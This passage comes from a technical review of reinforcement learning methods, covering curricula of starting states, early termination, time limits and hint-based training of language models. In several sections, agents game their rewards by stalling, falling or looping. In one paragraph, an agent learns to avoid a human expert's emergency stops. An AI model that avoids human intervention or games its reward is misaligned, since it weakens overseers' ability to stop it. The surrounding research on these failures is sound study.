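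The researchers reported the best score they obtained for each of the other methods, so the comparison, if anything, favours those methods. Even so, random starts along the demonstration did nearly as well as ordered ones. The corridor shows why. If each episode starts at a randomly chosen junction, an agent with a value table learns the whole corridor in about 430 episodes. That is ten times as many as with ordered starts, but still a tiny fraction of 2.1 million.

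The order of the starting points mattered more in Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up. An agent that received a reward only at the end of the game learned to beat strong opponents when its starting point moved backward through a winner's game, while agents with random or normal starts learned almost nothing. After training on 100 maps, it won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new ones, compared with about 250 for an average player. None of the methods produced an agent that could solve new mazes, perhaps because 100 mazes were too few to learn from.

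### Returning to states the agent has found

Go-Explore, a family of methods from Uber's AI laboratory, needs neither a demonstration nor a known goal state. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that keeps an archive of the states it has visited. It picks an archived state, restores the simulator to it, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new kind of state to the archive. To keep the archive small, it treats game screens as the same if they look alike at low resolution.

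In the corridor, a program that always went back to the furthest junction it had found would need only about 20 returns to reach the exit. An ordinary agent must pass through the earlier junctions again each time, and any random action on the way can put it in a side room.

The archive yields a sequence of actions that worked once. A second stage uses this sequence as a demonstration to train a policy, moving the starting point back through it as in the work of Salimans and Chen. During this stage the game randomly repeats actions, so the agent has to learn to cope with variation. All the scores in the table come from this harder version of the games.

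| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|
| Average human player | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, using screen images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, also given the agent's position and similar facts | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore without restoring states, given the same facts | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The facts in the fourth row included room numbers and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which keys the agent held. The program used them to determine which differences between states were worth exploring, and its score exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million. An early version described in *Go-Explore* (2019) averaged 43,763 from images and 666,474 with such facts.

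Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes one behind a latched door. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

Most of these methods need a simulator that can save and restore its state. This is easy with video games, and with language models, where a partly written solution can serve as a start. With a physical robot, someone would have to put every object back by hand. The version of Go-Explore in the last row of the table avoids the need to restore states by training the agent to travel back to a chosen state itself. The return trip takes time in every episode, but the agent learns skills on the way that help it explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, exploring with the learned policy eventually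 found more than four times as many new kinds of state as taking random actions did.

Learning to travel back also keeps the agent from relying on luck. If it reached an archived state through a one-in-a-thousand accident, restoring the simulator lets it resume from that state every time, even though no policy can reach it reliably from the real start. Ecoffet and colleagues didn't find this to be a serious obstacle in their experiments, but they expect that it could be in other tasks.

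### Why a wide range of starts helps

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave the main theoretical reason for changing where episodes start. They assumed the designer can begin episodes from a chosen *restart distribution* μ, as well as from the real start distribution ρ.

Their argument uses the *advantage* A(s, a), which is how much better it is to take action a in state s, and then follow the current policy, than to follow the current policy from the outset. The difference in value between an optimal policy π* and the current policy π is

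J(π*) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · (the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions)

where the average covers the states that the *optimal* policy visits. But the policy gradient weights each state by how often the *current* policy visits it. A coin-tossing agent that starts at the first junction reaches the last one in 1 of 524,288 episodes, so the gradient almost ignores the improvement it could make there. An optimal agent passes that junction every time.

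Starting from μ reduces this mismatch. Let d*(s) be the share of its time that an optimal policy spends in state s after a real start, and d_μ(s) the share that the current policy spends there after a start from μ, with later steps discounted in both cases. Suppose training continues until no change of policy would gain more than ε on average over the states the agent visits in training. Then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (ε/(1 − γ)) · max_s d*(s)/d_μ(s)

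with both values measured from the real starts. For the coin-tossing agent, the largest ratio at any junction is 524,288 if every episode begins at the first junction. If the designer spreads the starts evenly over all 20, the largest ratio is 20. A small remaining ε then means that the policy really is close to optimal, and not just that the agent rarely sees the places where it goes wrong.

*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that such a ratio is finite only if the distribution used in training includes every state that the other one does. It also shows that the ratio is at most the number of states when starts are spread evenly. That limit is useful for 20 junctions but too large to be useful for a robot with cameras. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge to start the agent in states that an optimal policy tends to visit, and a good demonstration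 provides such states.

Agarwal and colleagues later proved that a standard policy-gradient method, with exact gradients and separate parameters for each state, eventually finds an optimal policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state. They left open whether it always does so without that condition. For a related method, their bound on the training time grows with the square of the mismatch. Natural policy gradient doesn't need wide starts if it has the exact advantage of every action, but an agent that must estimate those advantages still has to visit the relevant states.

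Where the agent starts matters less in tasks that never end and count only the average reward per step. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out that the long-run behaviour in such a task doesn't depend on where it began, so no choice of start can limit the mismatch.

### Robots that start everywhere at once

If wide coverage is what matters, a designer might not need a curriculum, although the ring and key experiments seem to contradict this because agents trained from evenly spread starts learned very little. Florensa and colleagues saw one possible cause in their maze. The first batch of training episodes contained only a few successes. Sometimes these all came from the same side of the goal, and the agent then learned to move in the same direction from everywhere. Larger batches would contain successes from more directions.

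Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale with OmniReset, a system described in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, a program prepares four sets of starting states for a simulated robot arm. The arm starts anywhere above the table in the first set, close to the object in the second, holding the object in mid-air in the third, and touching the object when it is almost in place in the fourth. Training with PPO then draws starting states at random from all four sets.

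The agents still learned backwards, first succeeding from starts near the goal and later from the rest. With fewer simulations running in parallel, they made progress only near the goal. The researchers think that large batches prevent forgetting, because each update still includes situations that the agent can already handle. Their reward combined a sparse term with terms for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to the goal, with the same weights in every task.

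The OmniReset paper compares its method with three others that each had 100 successful demonstrations. One chose starting points from the demonstrations based on the agent's success, much like DemoStart, a 2025 method for training robot hands. Another, DeepMimic, started the agent at random points along a demonstration and rewarded it for following the demonstration. These methods made some progress when the object always began in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could begin anywhere in a 40 by 30 centimetre area. OmniReset reached high success rates in both cases.

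To move the skills to a real robot, the researchers trained a second policy to imitate the first using camera images alone, so the simulator was needed only during training.

| Success rate | Insert a peg | Screw in a table leg | Insert a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, in simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Camera policy, in simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera policy, on the real robot | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
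| Camera policy, on the real robot, first try | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |

In most of the successful peg trials, the robot first dropped the peg or missed, then tried again. An agent that has started from thousands of awkward positions has practised recovering from them. A policy that imitated 100 human demonstrations on the real robot succeeded only about 2% of the time, but the camera policy had learned from 80,000 simulated demonstrations, so this comparison is weak evidence about the choice of starts.

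### What happens to the objective

Changing where the agent starts does not change the rewards. An agent that rides a bicycle in circles still gets no reward for it, wherever it starts. But the new starts change how much each state counts in the training objective. Training maximises the expected return from the training start distribution μ, while the designers care about the expected return from the task's own start distribution ρ.

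In principle, the task with changed starts can have the same solution as the original task. Agarwal and colleagues cite a theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus that some policy is optimal from every state at once. If the agent can represent that policy and training finds it, it doesn't matter how often each start is used. The state must include everything relevant to the decision, such as the time left if there is a deadline. The training episodes must also cover the situations that arise in real use. On a route with 20 junctions, an agent trained only from the last three can succeed in every training episode and still choose at random at the other 17.

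How often training episodes start in each place matters if the agent can't represent the best policy. Suppose a robot without memory works in two storerooms that look identical to its camera. The door is on the left in room A and on the right in room B, but the robot has to pick one direction for both. In real use it starts in room A 90% of the time, so it should go left. If 80% of training episodes start in room B, perhaps because B is closer to the goal, the robot learns to go right. It then succeeds in 80% of training episodes but only 10% of real ones. A robot that could tell the rooms apart would learn to leave both, whatever the proportions.

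Kakade and Langford warn about this problem and suggest mixing some real starts into the training distribution. In the storeroom example, the robot learns to go left once more than 43% of starts are real. In Backplay's final phase, every episode begins at the real start, so the training objective again matches the intended one. But a robot with limited capacity may then forget how to handle the other starts.

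Selecting starts by success rate introduces its own bias. Reverse curriculum generation drops a start once the agent succeeds there more than 90% of the time. If most real episodes begin in such states, the agent gets little practice at raising its success rate from 91% to 99%. The stored starts in step 2 bring some of these states back, mainly to stop the agent from forgetting what it has learned. The method can also train the agent on starts it doesn't need, because it expands from the goal in all directions, including those from which no real episode comes.

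Some starting states may be impossible in the real task. Suppose a designer starts a game-playing agent at the final door with two keys, although the real route never supplies more than one. The agent may learn to use a key on a side room full of treasure. If the agent kept a separate table entry for each number of keys, this would only waste training time. A neural network might generalize the habit to the real game, where the agent would use its only key on the side room and have none for the final door.

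A poor demonstration can make the best policy harder to find, though it doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose the recorded route to the goal takes 60 steps, and a shortcut near the real start takes 20. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the shortcut gives a return of 0.83 and the recorded route 0.55. By the time the start has moved all the way back, the agent reliably gets 0.55, and almost any step away from its usual route lowers its return. An untrained agent would have no route to unlearn. Resnick and colleagues expect their method to do worse than ordinary training in mazes like this.

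In their experiments, however, agents often improved on their demonstrations. When the demonstrations in the 100 mazes were ten steps too long, the agents still found the shortest path in 54% of cases. They found it in only 31% with perfect demonstrations, but probably only because the researchers kept the demonstrations equally long, so the shortest path was shorter when the demonstrations were imperfect. The agents of Yin and colleagues also found solutions that their starting states didn't suggest. Many episodes of the drawer task began with the robot already gripping the drawer, but the trained robot flipped the drawer over and pushed it into place without ever gripping it.

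## Ending failed episodes early

Early termination means ending an episode as soon as the agent fails, instead of waiting for the time limit. In the corridor, this shortened the average random episode from 20 steps to 2.

Early termination can save even more when a robot is learning to walk. Suppose the robot makes 30 decisions a second, an episode lasts 20 seconds, and the untrained robot falls after one second. Without early termination, 95% of the training data shows the robot on the floor. Ending each episode at the fall fits 20 attempts into the same 600 steps. *DeepMimic*, a 2018 paper by Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, adds that a neural network trained mostly on unrecoverable states devotes much of its capacity to modelling them. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements, also ends episodes early to keep such states out of the data.

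### Learning a backflip

Peng and colleagues trained simulated characters to copy short recordings of people walking, kicking and doing flips. At each step, the character received a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how closely it matched the recording. If its torso or head touched the ground, the episode ended and it received no more reward.

Each episode also started at a random point in the recording. A character learning a flip therefore sometimes starts in mid-air and experiences the rewarding part from the start of training. If it always started on the ground, it would need a well-coordinated jump before it could discover that turning over in mid-air earns reward, and until it could land, jumping would lower its return.

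The researchers then removed each technique in turn. In the final test, all characters began at a fixed starting point and no episode ended early. The table shows their scores as a share of the highest possible return.

| Movement | Both techniques | Without random starts | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Backflip | 79.1% | 73.0% | 37.9% |
| Sideways flip | 82.3% | 71.7% | 35.5% |
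| Spinning kick | 84.8% | 85.8% | 35.8% |

Without early termination, the scores for the three acrobatic movements fell by more than half. In one local optimum, the character fell over and mimed the movement on the ground. Walking needed neither early termination nor random starts. The scores understate the value of random starts, because the character trained without them scored 73.0% on the backflip even though it only made a small hop backwards and never turned over. Most of the figures come from a single training run, though the researchers saw the same behaviour when they repeated runs.

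In this experiment, early termination kept fallen characters out of the training data and removed the reward they could have earned by miming. The results don't show how much each effect contributed.

### When falling beats standing

Ending an episode early affects the agent's return, because every reward after the end counts as zero. In DeepMimic every reward was positive, so ending the episode when the character fell always lowered its return. If the rewards are negative, ending the episode at a fall can raise the return, because the agent avoids further penalties.

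Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, a robot gets a reward of −1 at each step, and a fall ends the episode. A robot that stands until the end gets a total of −100, while one that falls at step 5 gets −5, so the robot learns to fall. Without early termination, it would get −100 whether it fell or not.

A penalty for falling can reverse this. With a penalty P, falling at step 5 gives −5 − P, so standing is better once P exceeds 95. For standing to be better than falling at the first step, P must exceed 99. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots, uses a large fixed penalty. *AGILE* (2026) instead uses the agent's value estimates when an episode ends in failure. In a task where a humanoid robot had to stand up, this led to fewer failures than a hand-tuned penalty, and the results varied less across five training runs.

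The designer can also add a bonus b to the reward of −1 at each step, so an episode of n steps gives n(b − 1). With b = 1.5, falling at step 5 gives 2.5 and standing for all 100 steps gives 50. *SoloParkour* (2024) adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total to zero.

If the bonus b is too large, the robot gets more reward by stalling than by reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can walk to the goal in 40 steps, and reaching it gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. With b = 1.5, walking there gives 40 × 0.5 + 50 = 70, compared with 50 for standing still. With b = 2, walking gives 90 and standing still gives 100. The robot does better by avoiding the goal whenever b is above about 1.83.

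A survival bonus can also make an agent too cautious in a task with no goal to reach. In one experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. *GeCCo* (2025) ends an episode when a legged robot has made no progress for 8 seconds, which discourages stalling as long as the robot would have earned more by continuing.

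Early termination cannot change the best policy if that policy never enters the states where episodes end early, and if ending there is worth no more to the agent than continuing. The corridor meets both conditions, because an agent in a side room can only get a reward of zero anyway. The robot that is penalized 1 per step fails the second, because falling at step 5 lets it avoid another 95 in penalties.

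### A pendulum with one parameter

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, plotted this problem for a pendulum that has to balance upright. The cost of each step is α² + τ², where α is the angle from upright in radians and τ is the torque the agent applies. The policy τ = θα has a single parameter, θ, so the researchers could plot the average cost as a curve over θ.

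Without early termination, the curve has two valleys. The lower one, at about θ = −0.1, contains the policies that balance the pendulum. The other, near θ = 0, is a local optimum where the agent saves effort by letting the pendulum hang down.

The researchers then ended each episode when the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. The valley at θ = 0 disappeared, but a new one formed near θ = 0.5, where the agent pushes the pendulum over to stop the costs. Either adding a survival bonus or replacing the costs with the positive reward e^(−α²) + e^(−τ²) removed the new valley. Under this reward, an upright pendulum earns 2 per step, and a hanging one would earn about 1 for using no torque if the episode continued.

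Early termination also smoothed the plots for a simulated humanoid learning to walk. These plots are less conclusive, because each shows only a two-dimensional slice of the parameter space of a network with over 2 million parameters. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest combining early termination with positive rewards by default, since the designer then doesn't have to tune a penalty or bonus. In a related pendulum experiment, however, optimisation was slower with positive rewards than with negative ones.

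### Imitation learners that loop or give up

Positive rewards also favour long episodes, which can be a problem when the agent should finish quickly. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues studied this in GAIL, a method in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is usually either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative.

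To show the effect of the reward's sign alone, the researchers replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5. Every action then earned a reward of 0.69, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, the one-legged robot task, where a fall ends the episode. But with the usual positive reward and a trained discriminator, an agent controlling a robot arm failed completely at a task that required speed, despite 600 demonstrations.

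Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when an agent prefers to loop. They assumed an ideal discriminator that pays R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent that has copied the expert up to the last step can finish and earn R once more. It can also alternate forever between a wrong action and an expert one, which earns

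γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

The loop is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62, and about 50 times as much when γ = 0.99.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues built two tests for this bias in *DERAIL* (2020). In both, an agent can move between two states for 10 steps or end the episode early. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second, while another implementation did the opposite. An algorithm may therefore score highly on a task like Hopper only because the sign of the reward happens to suit the task.

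Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever and letting the discriminator learn a reward for that state. If the demonstrations end at the goal, the agent then has a reason to end there too. With this change, the robot arm learned its task.

Jena and colleagues object that using a single end state treats reaching a goal the same as stepping into lava. In three grid worlds with both good and bad endings, their version of the corrected method settled on poor policies, based on results averaged over three runs. They propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for others. Their proof that this reward prevents both looping and giving up assumes an ideal discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent trained with this reward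 often learns to end the episode, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's actions and most rewards are negative.

### Running out of time is different from failing

Most training episodes have a time limit, often just to give the agent more varied experience. If the program treats a time-out as a failure, the agent's value estimates become wrong.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and can walk indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, its value is 100. After each step, the program moves its value estimate towards a target:

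- r, if the robot fell
- r + γV(s′), if the episode continues or only the time ran out

At the time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program treats the time-out as a fall, the target is 1. The robot's observations don't include the time, so the same walking position sometimes gets a target of 100 and sometimes 1, and the estimate ends up between the two. A shaping potential should also keep its usual value at a time-out, although it must be zero after a real ending.

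Pardo and colleagues tested the correct targets with PPO, using ten random seeds, and their agents did much better than standard ones on Hopper and on a two-legged walking task. Even when training episodes lasted only 200 steps, the agent trained with the correct targets learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) makes the same distinction for four-legged robots, ending an episode as a failure only when a part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground.

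If the deadline is part of the task, rewards after it should count as zero, and the agent needs the time left as an input. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent earns 1 for jumping into a trap and then loses 1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, which an agent without that input can't learn. When they gave the Hopper agent the time left and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. That is the right behaviour if the designers want the greatest distance in 300 steps, but not if they want a robot that keeps hopping.

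The distinction between a real ending and a time limit also matters when a person can stop the robot. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop while an agent was improving an existing policy. When the program treated a stop as a real ending, the agent learned to avoid stops even though they carried no penalty, because each one cut off all the other reward it could have earned. Its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore let the value estimates continue past a stop, as they would at a time limit.

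### Robots that have to get up again

Many programs for training humanoid robots end an episode when the robot strays too far from a recorded movement. In the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), for example, an episode ends if the pelvis is more than 25 centimetres from its intended position. But if episodes always end when the robot falls, it never practises getting up.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, made termination random. While the robot's height is off by more than 25 centimetres or its orientation by more than 90 degrees, the episode has a 0.5% chance of ending at each step. At 50 steps a second, this gives the robot 4 seconds on average to recover, with a 37% chance of getting longer.

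They tested recovery with 40 strong pushes during one dance. The robot trained with random termination resumed accurate tracking after 90% of the pushes, compared with 55% for a version trained without it. A third version, which ended an episode only after 200 consecutive steps outside the limits, recovered after 97.5% of the pushes, only three more than the version with random termination.

With the fixed grace period, however, the robot sometimes stood still while the recording moved past a difficult part, then started following it again. With random termination, every step outside the limits risks ending the episode. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) also uses a fixed grace period, of 3 seconds, so its robots might learn to do the same. When Yang and colleagues removed termination for bad tracking altogether, the average body-position error rose from 48.9 to 56.3 millimetres, and the robot tended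 to replace difficult movements with easier ones.

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) used random termination to make a four-legged robot respect safety limits. A chance p of ending at each step works like a lower discount factor, γ(1 − p). If the robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, a constant 0.5% chance of ending lowers its expected discounted return from 100 to about 67. This discourages violations only if the robot expects positive rewards, because a higher chance of ending is attractive when it expects negative ones.

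Other designers change the rules during training. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches on its termination rules only after a robot has trained for a while or can already follow the intended movement. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) reports that loose limits let an agent explore more, but tighter ones can help when fine-tuning a single difficult movement because they stop the agent from skipping the hard parts.

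Fixed termination rules can also produce a sequence of lessons. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026) taught a simulated humanoid to keep one foot on a rolling board and push with the other. It had no recording to copy, though it started from a policy that could already walk. Among other conditions, an episode ended if the foot on the board slipped by more than 5 centimetres, if both feet were on the board, or if the robot crouched too low. At first, most failures came from a slipping foot or a twisted body. As the robot learned to hold its stance, more episodes ended because the board had travelled beyond a limit of 1.4 metres.

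After training, the robot held the intended stance 97.6% of the time and moved the board at 0.27 metres per second, averaged over three runs. The researchers didn't remove the rules one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The distance limit may have discouraged fast movement, because the robot earned reward at every step for staying upright and holding its stance, and a faster board reached the limit and ended the episode sooner. Of the three trained robots, the slowest had the longest episodes and the highest reward.

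## Language models that never sample a correct answer

A language model working on a mathematics problem is in much the same position as the agent in the corridor. The state is the problem and the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The only reward usually comes at the end, when a program compares the final answer with the correct one.

Many developers train such models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes G responses to the same problem, and each response gets a score that compares its reward with the group's average:

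A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G)/G

GRPO also divides this score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though some versions skip that step. The update then raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive score and lowers it for every token in a response with a negative score. If one of eight responses is correct, its score before the division is 7/8, and the other seven get −1/8 each. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

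Suppose a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct response is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so the model writes about 1,000 responses for each group it can learn from. Larger groups don't reduce this number. A group of 64 contains a correct response 6.2% of the time, but it requires eight times as many responses.

Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics training set. The model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems.

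### A graph with ten branches

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this situation with a simple puzzle. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph, in which ten branches of ten nodes each lead out from a centre. It also names the node at the end of one branch, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to that node. A model that chose a branch at random and followed it without mistakes would be right one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model they tested, never produced a correct path, so it was probably making mistakes while following the branches.

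The researchers tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, using five responses per problem.
- VinePPO, which splits a response into steps and scores each step by how much it changes the model's chance of success. To estimate that chance, it lets the model finish the response several times from just before the step and from just after it.
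- The method of *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which adds similar step scores to the reward for the final answer, but measures the chance of success under a second model called the prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right and so should encourage varied attempts.

None of them ever earned a reward. Two of the methods were meant to provide dense feedback, but their step scores were also zero, because the estimated change is 0 − 0 when every continuation fails both before and after a step. The same would happen in the corridor, where the first correct turn raises the agent's chance of reaching the exit from about one in a million to two in a million. A handful of trial runs from each junction would almost never detect that difference. Prakash and Buvanesh trained these two slower methods for about five times as long as the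 others, in case they needed more time, but the success rate stayed at zero.

A better prover can supply nonzero step scores. The researchers trained one prover on graphs with five branches of five nodes, and it reached about 65% accuracy on the large graph. Another, trained on a mixture of both sizes, reached about 85%. Roughly half of the step scores were nonzero with the first prover, and 60% with the second. The model still solved no problems, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained, so steps that helped a prover didn't help the model.

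Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for another reason. When the model almost always fails, this method gives failed responses very large negative weights, which also drove the model to repeat characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the repetition but didn't lead to any successes. Qu and colleagues had similar results on hard mathematics problems. A bonus for randomness made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable, and rewarding the model for at least one success in k attempts worked worse than ordinary training.

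All four methods solved a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, on which the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO on this graph. Step scores can therefore speed up learning once a model succeeds occasionally, but these methods couldn't produce the first success.

### Which easier examples help

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by adding easier puzzles to the training set and leaving the algorithm unchanged. They used Dr. GRPO with equal numbers of large graphs and each kind of smaller graph.

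| Smaller graphs added | What the model learned | Solved the large graph |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | To search the graph | Yes |
| Two branches of five nodes | To explore two branches and then answer | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | To look the answer up in the list | No |
| All three kinds | To solve every size | Yes |

In the two failed mixtures, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved all the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones. It had learned shortcuts that worked on the small graphs. The model can sometimes solve a graph with five branches of five nodes, but doing so still requires following a branch to its end, going back and trying another. Examples like this are hard to identify in advance, so the researchers recommend including every available level of difficulty.

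Adding easier problems changes the mix of starting states but not the reward. The experiment used only one small model and one artificial task, and its result doesn't carry over to every set of problems.

Qu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in mathematics. They trained a model on 256 problems it almost never solved, both alone and together with another 256 it solved about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard ones than when it trained on them alone. In an experiment with just two problems, an easy problem closely related to the hard one helped slightly, while an equally easy but unrelated one slowed learning considerably. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on tasks that already earn reward and does little for the rest.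 The two studies are compatible if easy examples help mainly when they require the same procedure as the hard ones.

### Starting from a partial solution

A worked solution already contains intermediate states. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of reverse curriculum generation to text in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R3, gives the model a problem and most of a correct solution, and the model writes the rest. The model earns a reward only for a correct final answer, except that in mathematics a wrong answer earns 0.1 or 0.2 if it is a number.

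The researchers first moved the starting point backwards in five or six stages. Performance dropped sharply each time the stage changed, and the final results were only slightly better than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. They then mixed all the starting points from the beginning of training. With Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this version beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 4.1 percentage points on average over eight reasoning tasks. The figures come from the best point in each training run, which tends to overstate every method's performance.

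Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjust the starting point separately for each problem. Their algorithm, AdaBack, stores a range for the share of the solution to reveal, at first from 0 to 1. Each time the problem comes up, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a share ρ at random from the range and show the model that much of the solution.
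2. Let the model complete it several times and average the rewards.
3. If the average is below a threshold, make ρ the new lower end of the range.
4. Otherwise, make ρ the new upper end and reset the lower end to 0.

For example, if the model succeeds when shown 60% of the solution, the next share shown lies between 0 and 60%. If it then fails when shown 20%, the next share lies between 20% and 60%. Occasionally the algorithm shows none of the solution, so that the model also practises on the real task.

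To test this, the researchers built a task much like the corridor. The model reads 16 bits, and for each it writes a bit it chooses and then a second bit that must be the parity of the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous parity. Random guessing gets all 16 parities right once in 65,536 tries. A model with 1 billion parameters first learned the format by imitating 1,024 examples. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model then never got a reward above the 0.1 given for correct formatting. With AdaBack, it learned the task in fewer than 700 updates, while R3 took more than 16,000 to reach a reward of 0.8.

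The gains on school and competition mathematics were smaller. The table shows accuracy for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems from competitions. "Imitation" means that the model first learned to reproduce the worked solutions.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K in base 7 | Two GSM8K problems joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
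| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.4% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.4% | 36.7% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| AdaBack | 9.1% | 39.2% | 18.4% | 8.5% |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 9.5% | 43.2% | 24.5% | 11.3% |

The second row is the fairest comparison for AdaBack, because the model in the first row was never given the worked solutions. AdaBack's advantage was less consistent with a 3-billion-parameter model. After imitation, it scored 70.7% on GSM8K, compared with 72.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. AdaBack gave no benefit to models that could solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred updates. R3 also did slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8K with both model sizes, perhaps because its solutions divide neatly into lines.

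Like other start-state curricula, these methods leave the best policy unchanged as long as the model can learn to continue well from every point. AdaBack also reveals less of the solution as the model improves, which brings the training objective back towards the intended one.

### When the skill depends on the hint

Other methods put the partial solution in the prompt as a hint. Prompts in real use never include such hints, so a model could learn to do well with them but improve little without them.

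For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues' method POPE looks for the shortest opening of a reference solution from which the model succeeds at least once. Half of the training prompts include this partial solution, and the rest contain only the problem. The standard instruction asks the model to study the partial solution and then complete it. When the researchers instead told the model to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the partial solution, it solved more problems with the partial solution but did worse without it.

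Their explanation is that a model which restates and rechecks the hint writes text similar to what it might write unaided, so it learns to continue from places it can also reach by itself. A model that silently builds on the hint learns to finish solutions it would never have started. With the standard instruction, POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than ordinary reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right.

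A model can also come to rely on hints gradually. *Teach to Learn* (2026) describes a "hinted reward shift" in a model that wrote its own hints from reference solutions whenever it had failed a problem. Problems the model never solved unaided gave a signal only through the hinted attempts, so those attempts kept a large influence on the updates. The updates for solving with and without hints were often nearly at right angles, so progress on one did little for the other. With several hints per problem, accuracy without hints rose faster at first and then declined, while with a single hint it rose more slowly but kept improving.

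The remedy in *Teach to Learn* is to multiply the scores of hinted responses by a weight

β = min(1, κ · pᵏ), where p = (share of problems with no success) / (share with none + share with some successes and some failures)

Both shares are calculated from attempts without hints and averaged over recent updates. The designer chooses κ and k. If 60% of problems have no successes and 20% have mixed results, p is 0.75. If the shares later become 20% and 40%, p falls to 0.33 and the hinted responses count for less. When tested without hints on nine mathematics benchmarks, this method beat the best earlier method by an average of 1.0 to 4.3 points, depending on the model.

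Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct the mismatch directly with importance weights, a standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. In its basic form, such a weight is

w = π(y | x) / π(y | x, h)

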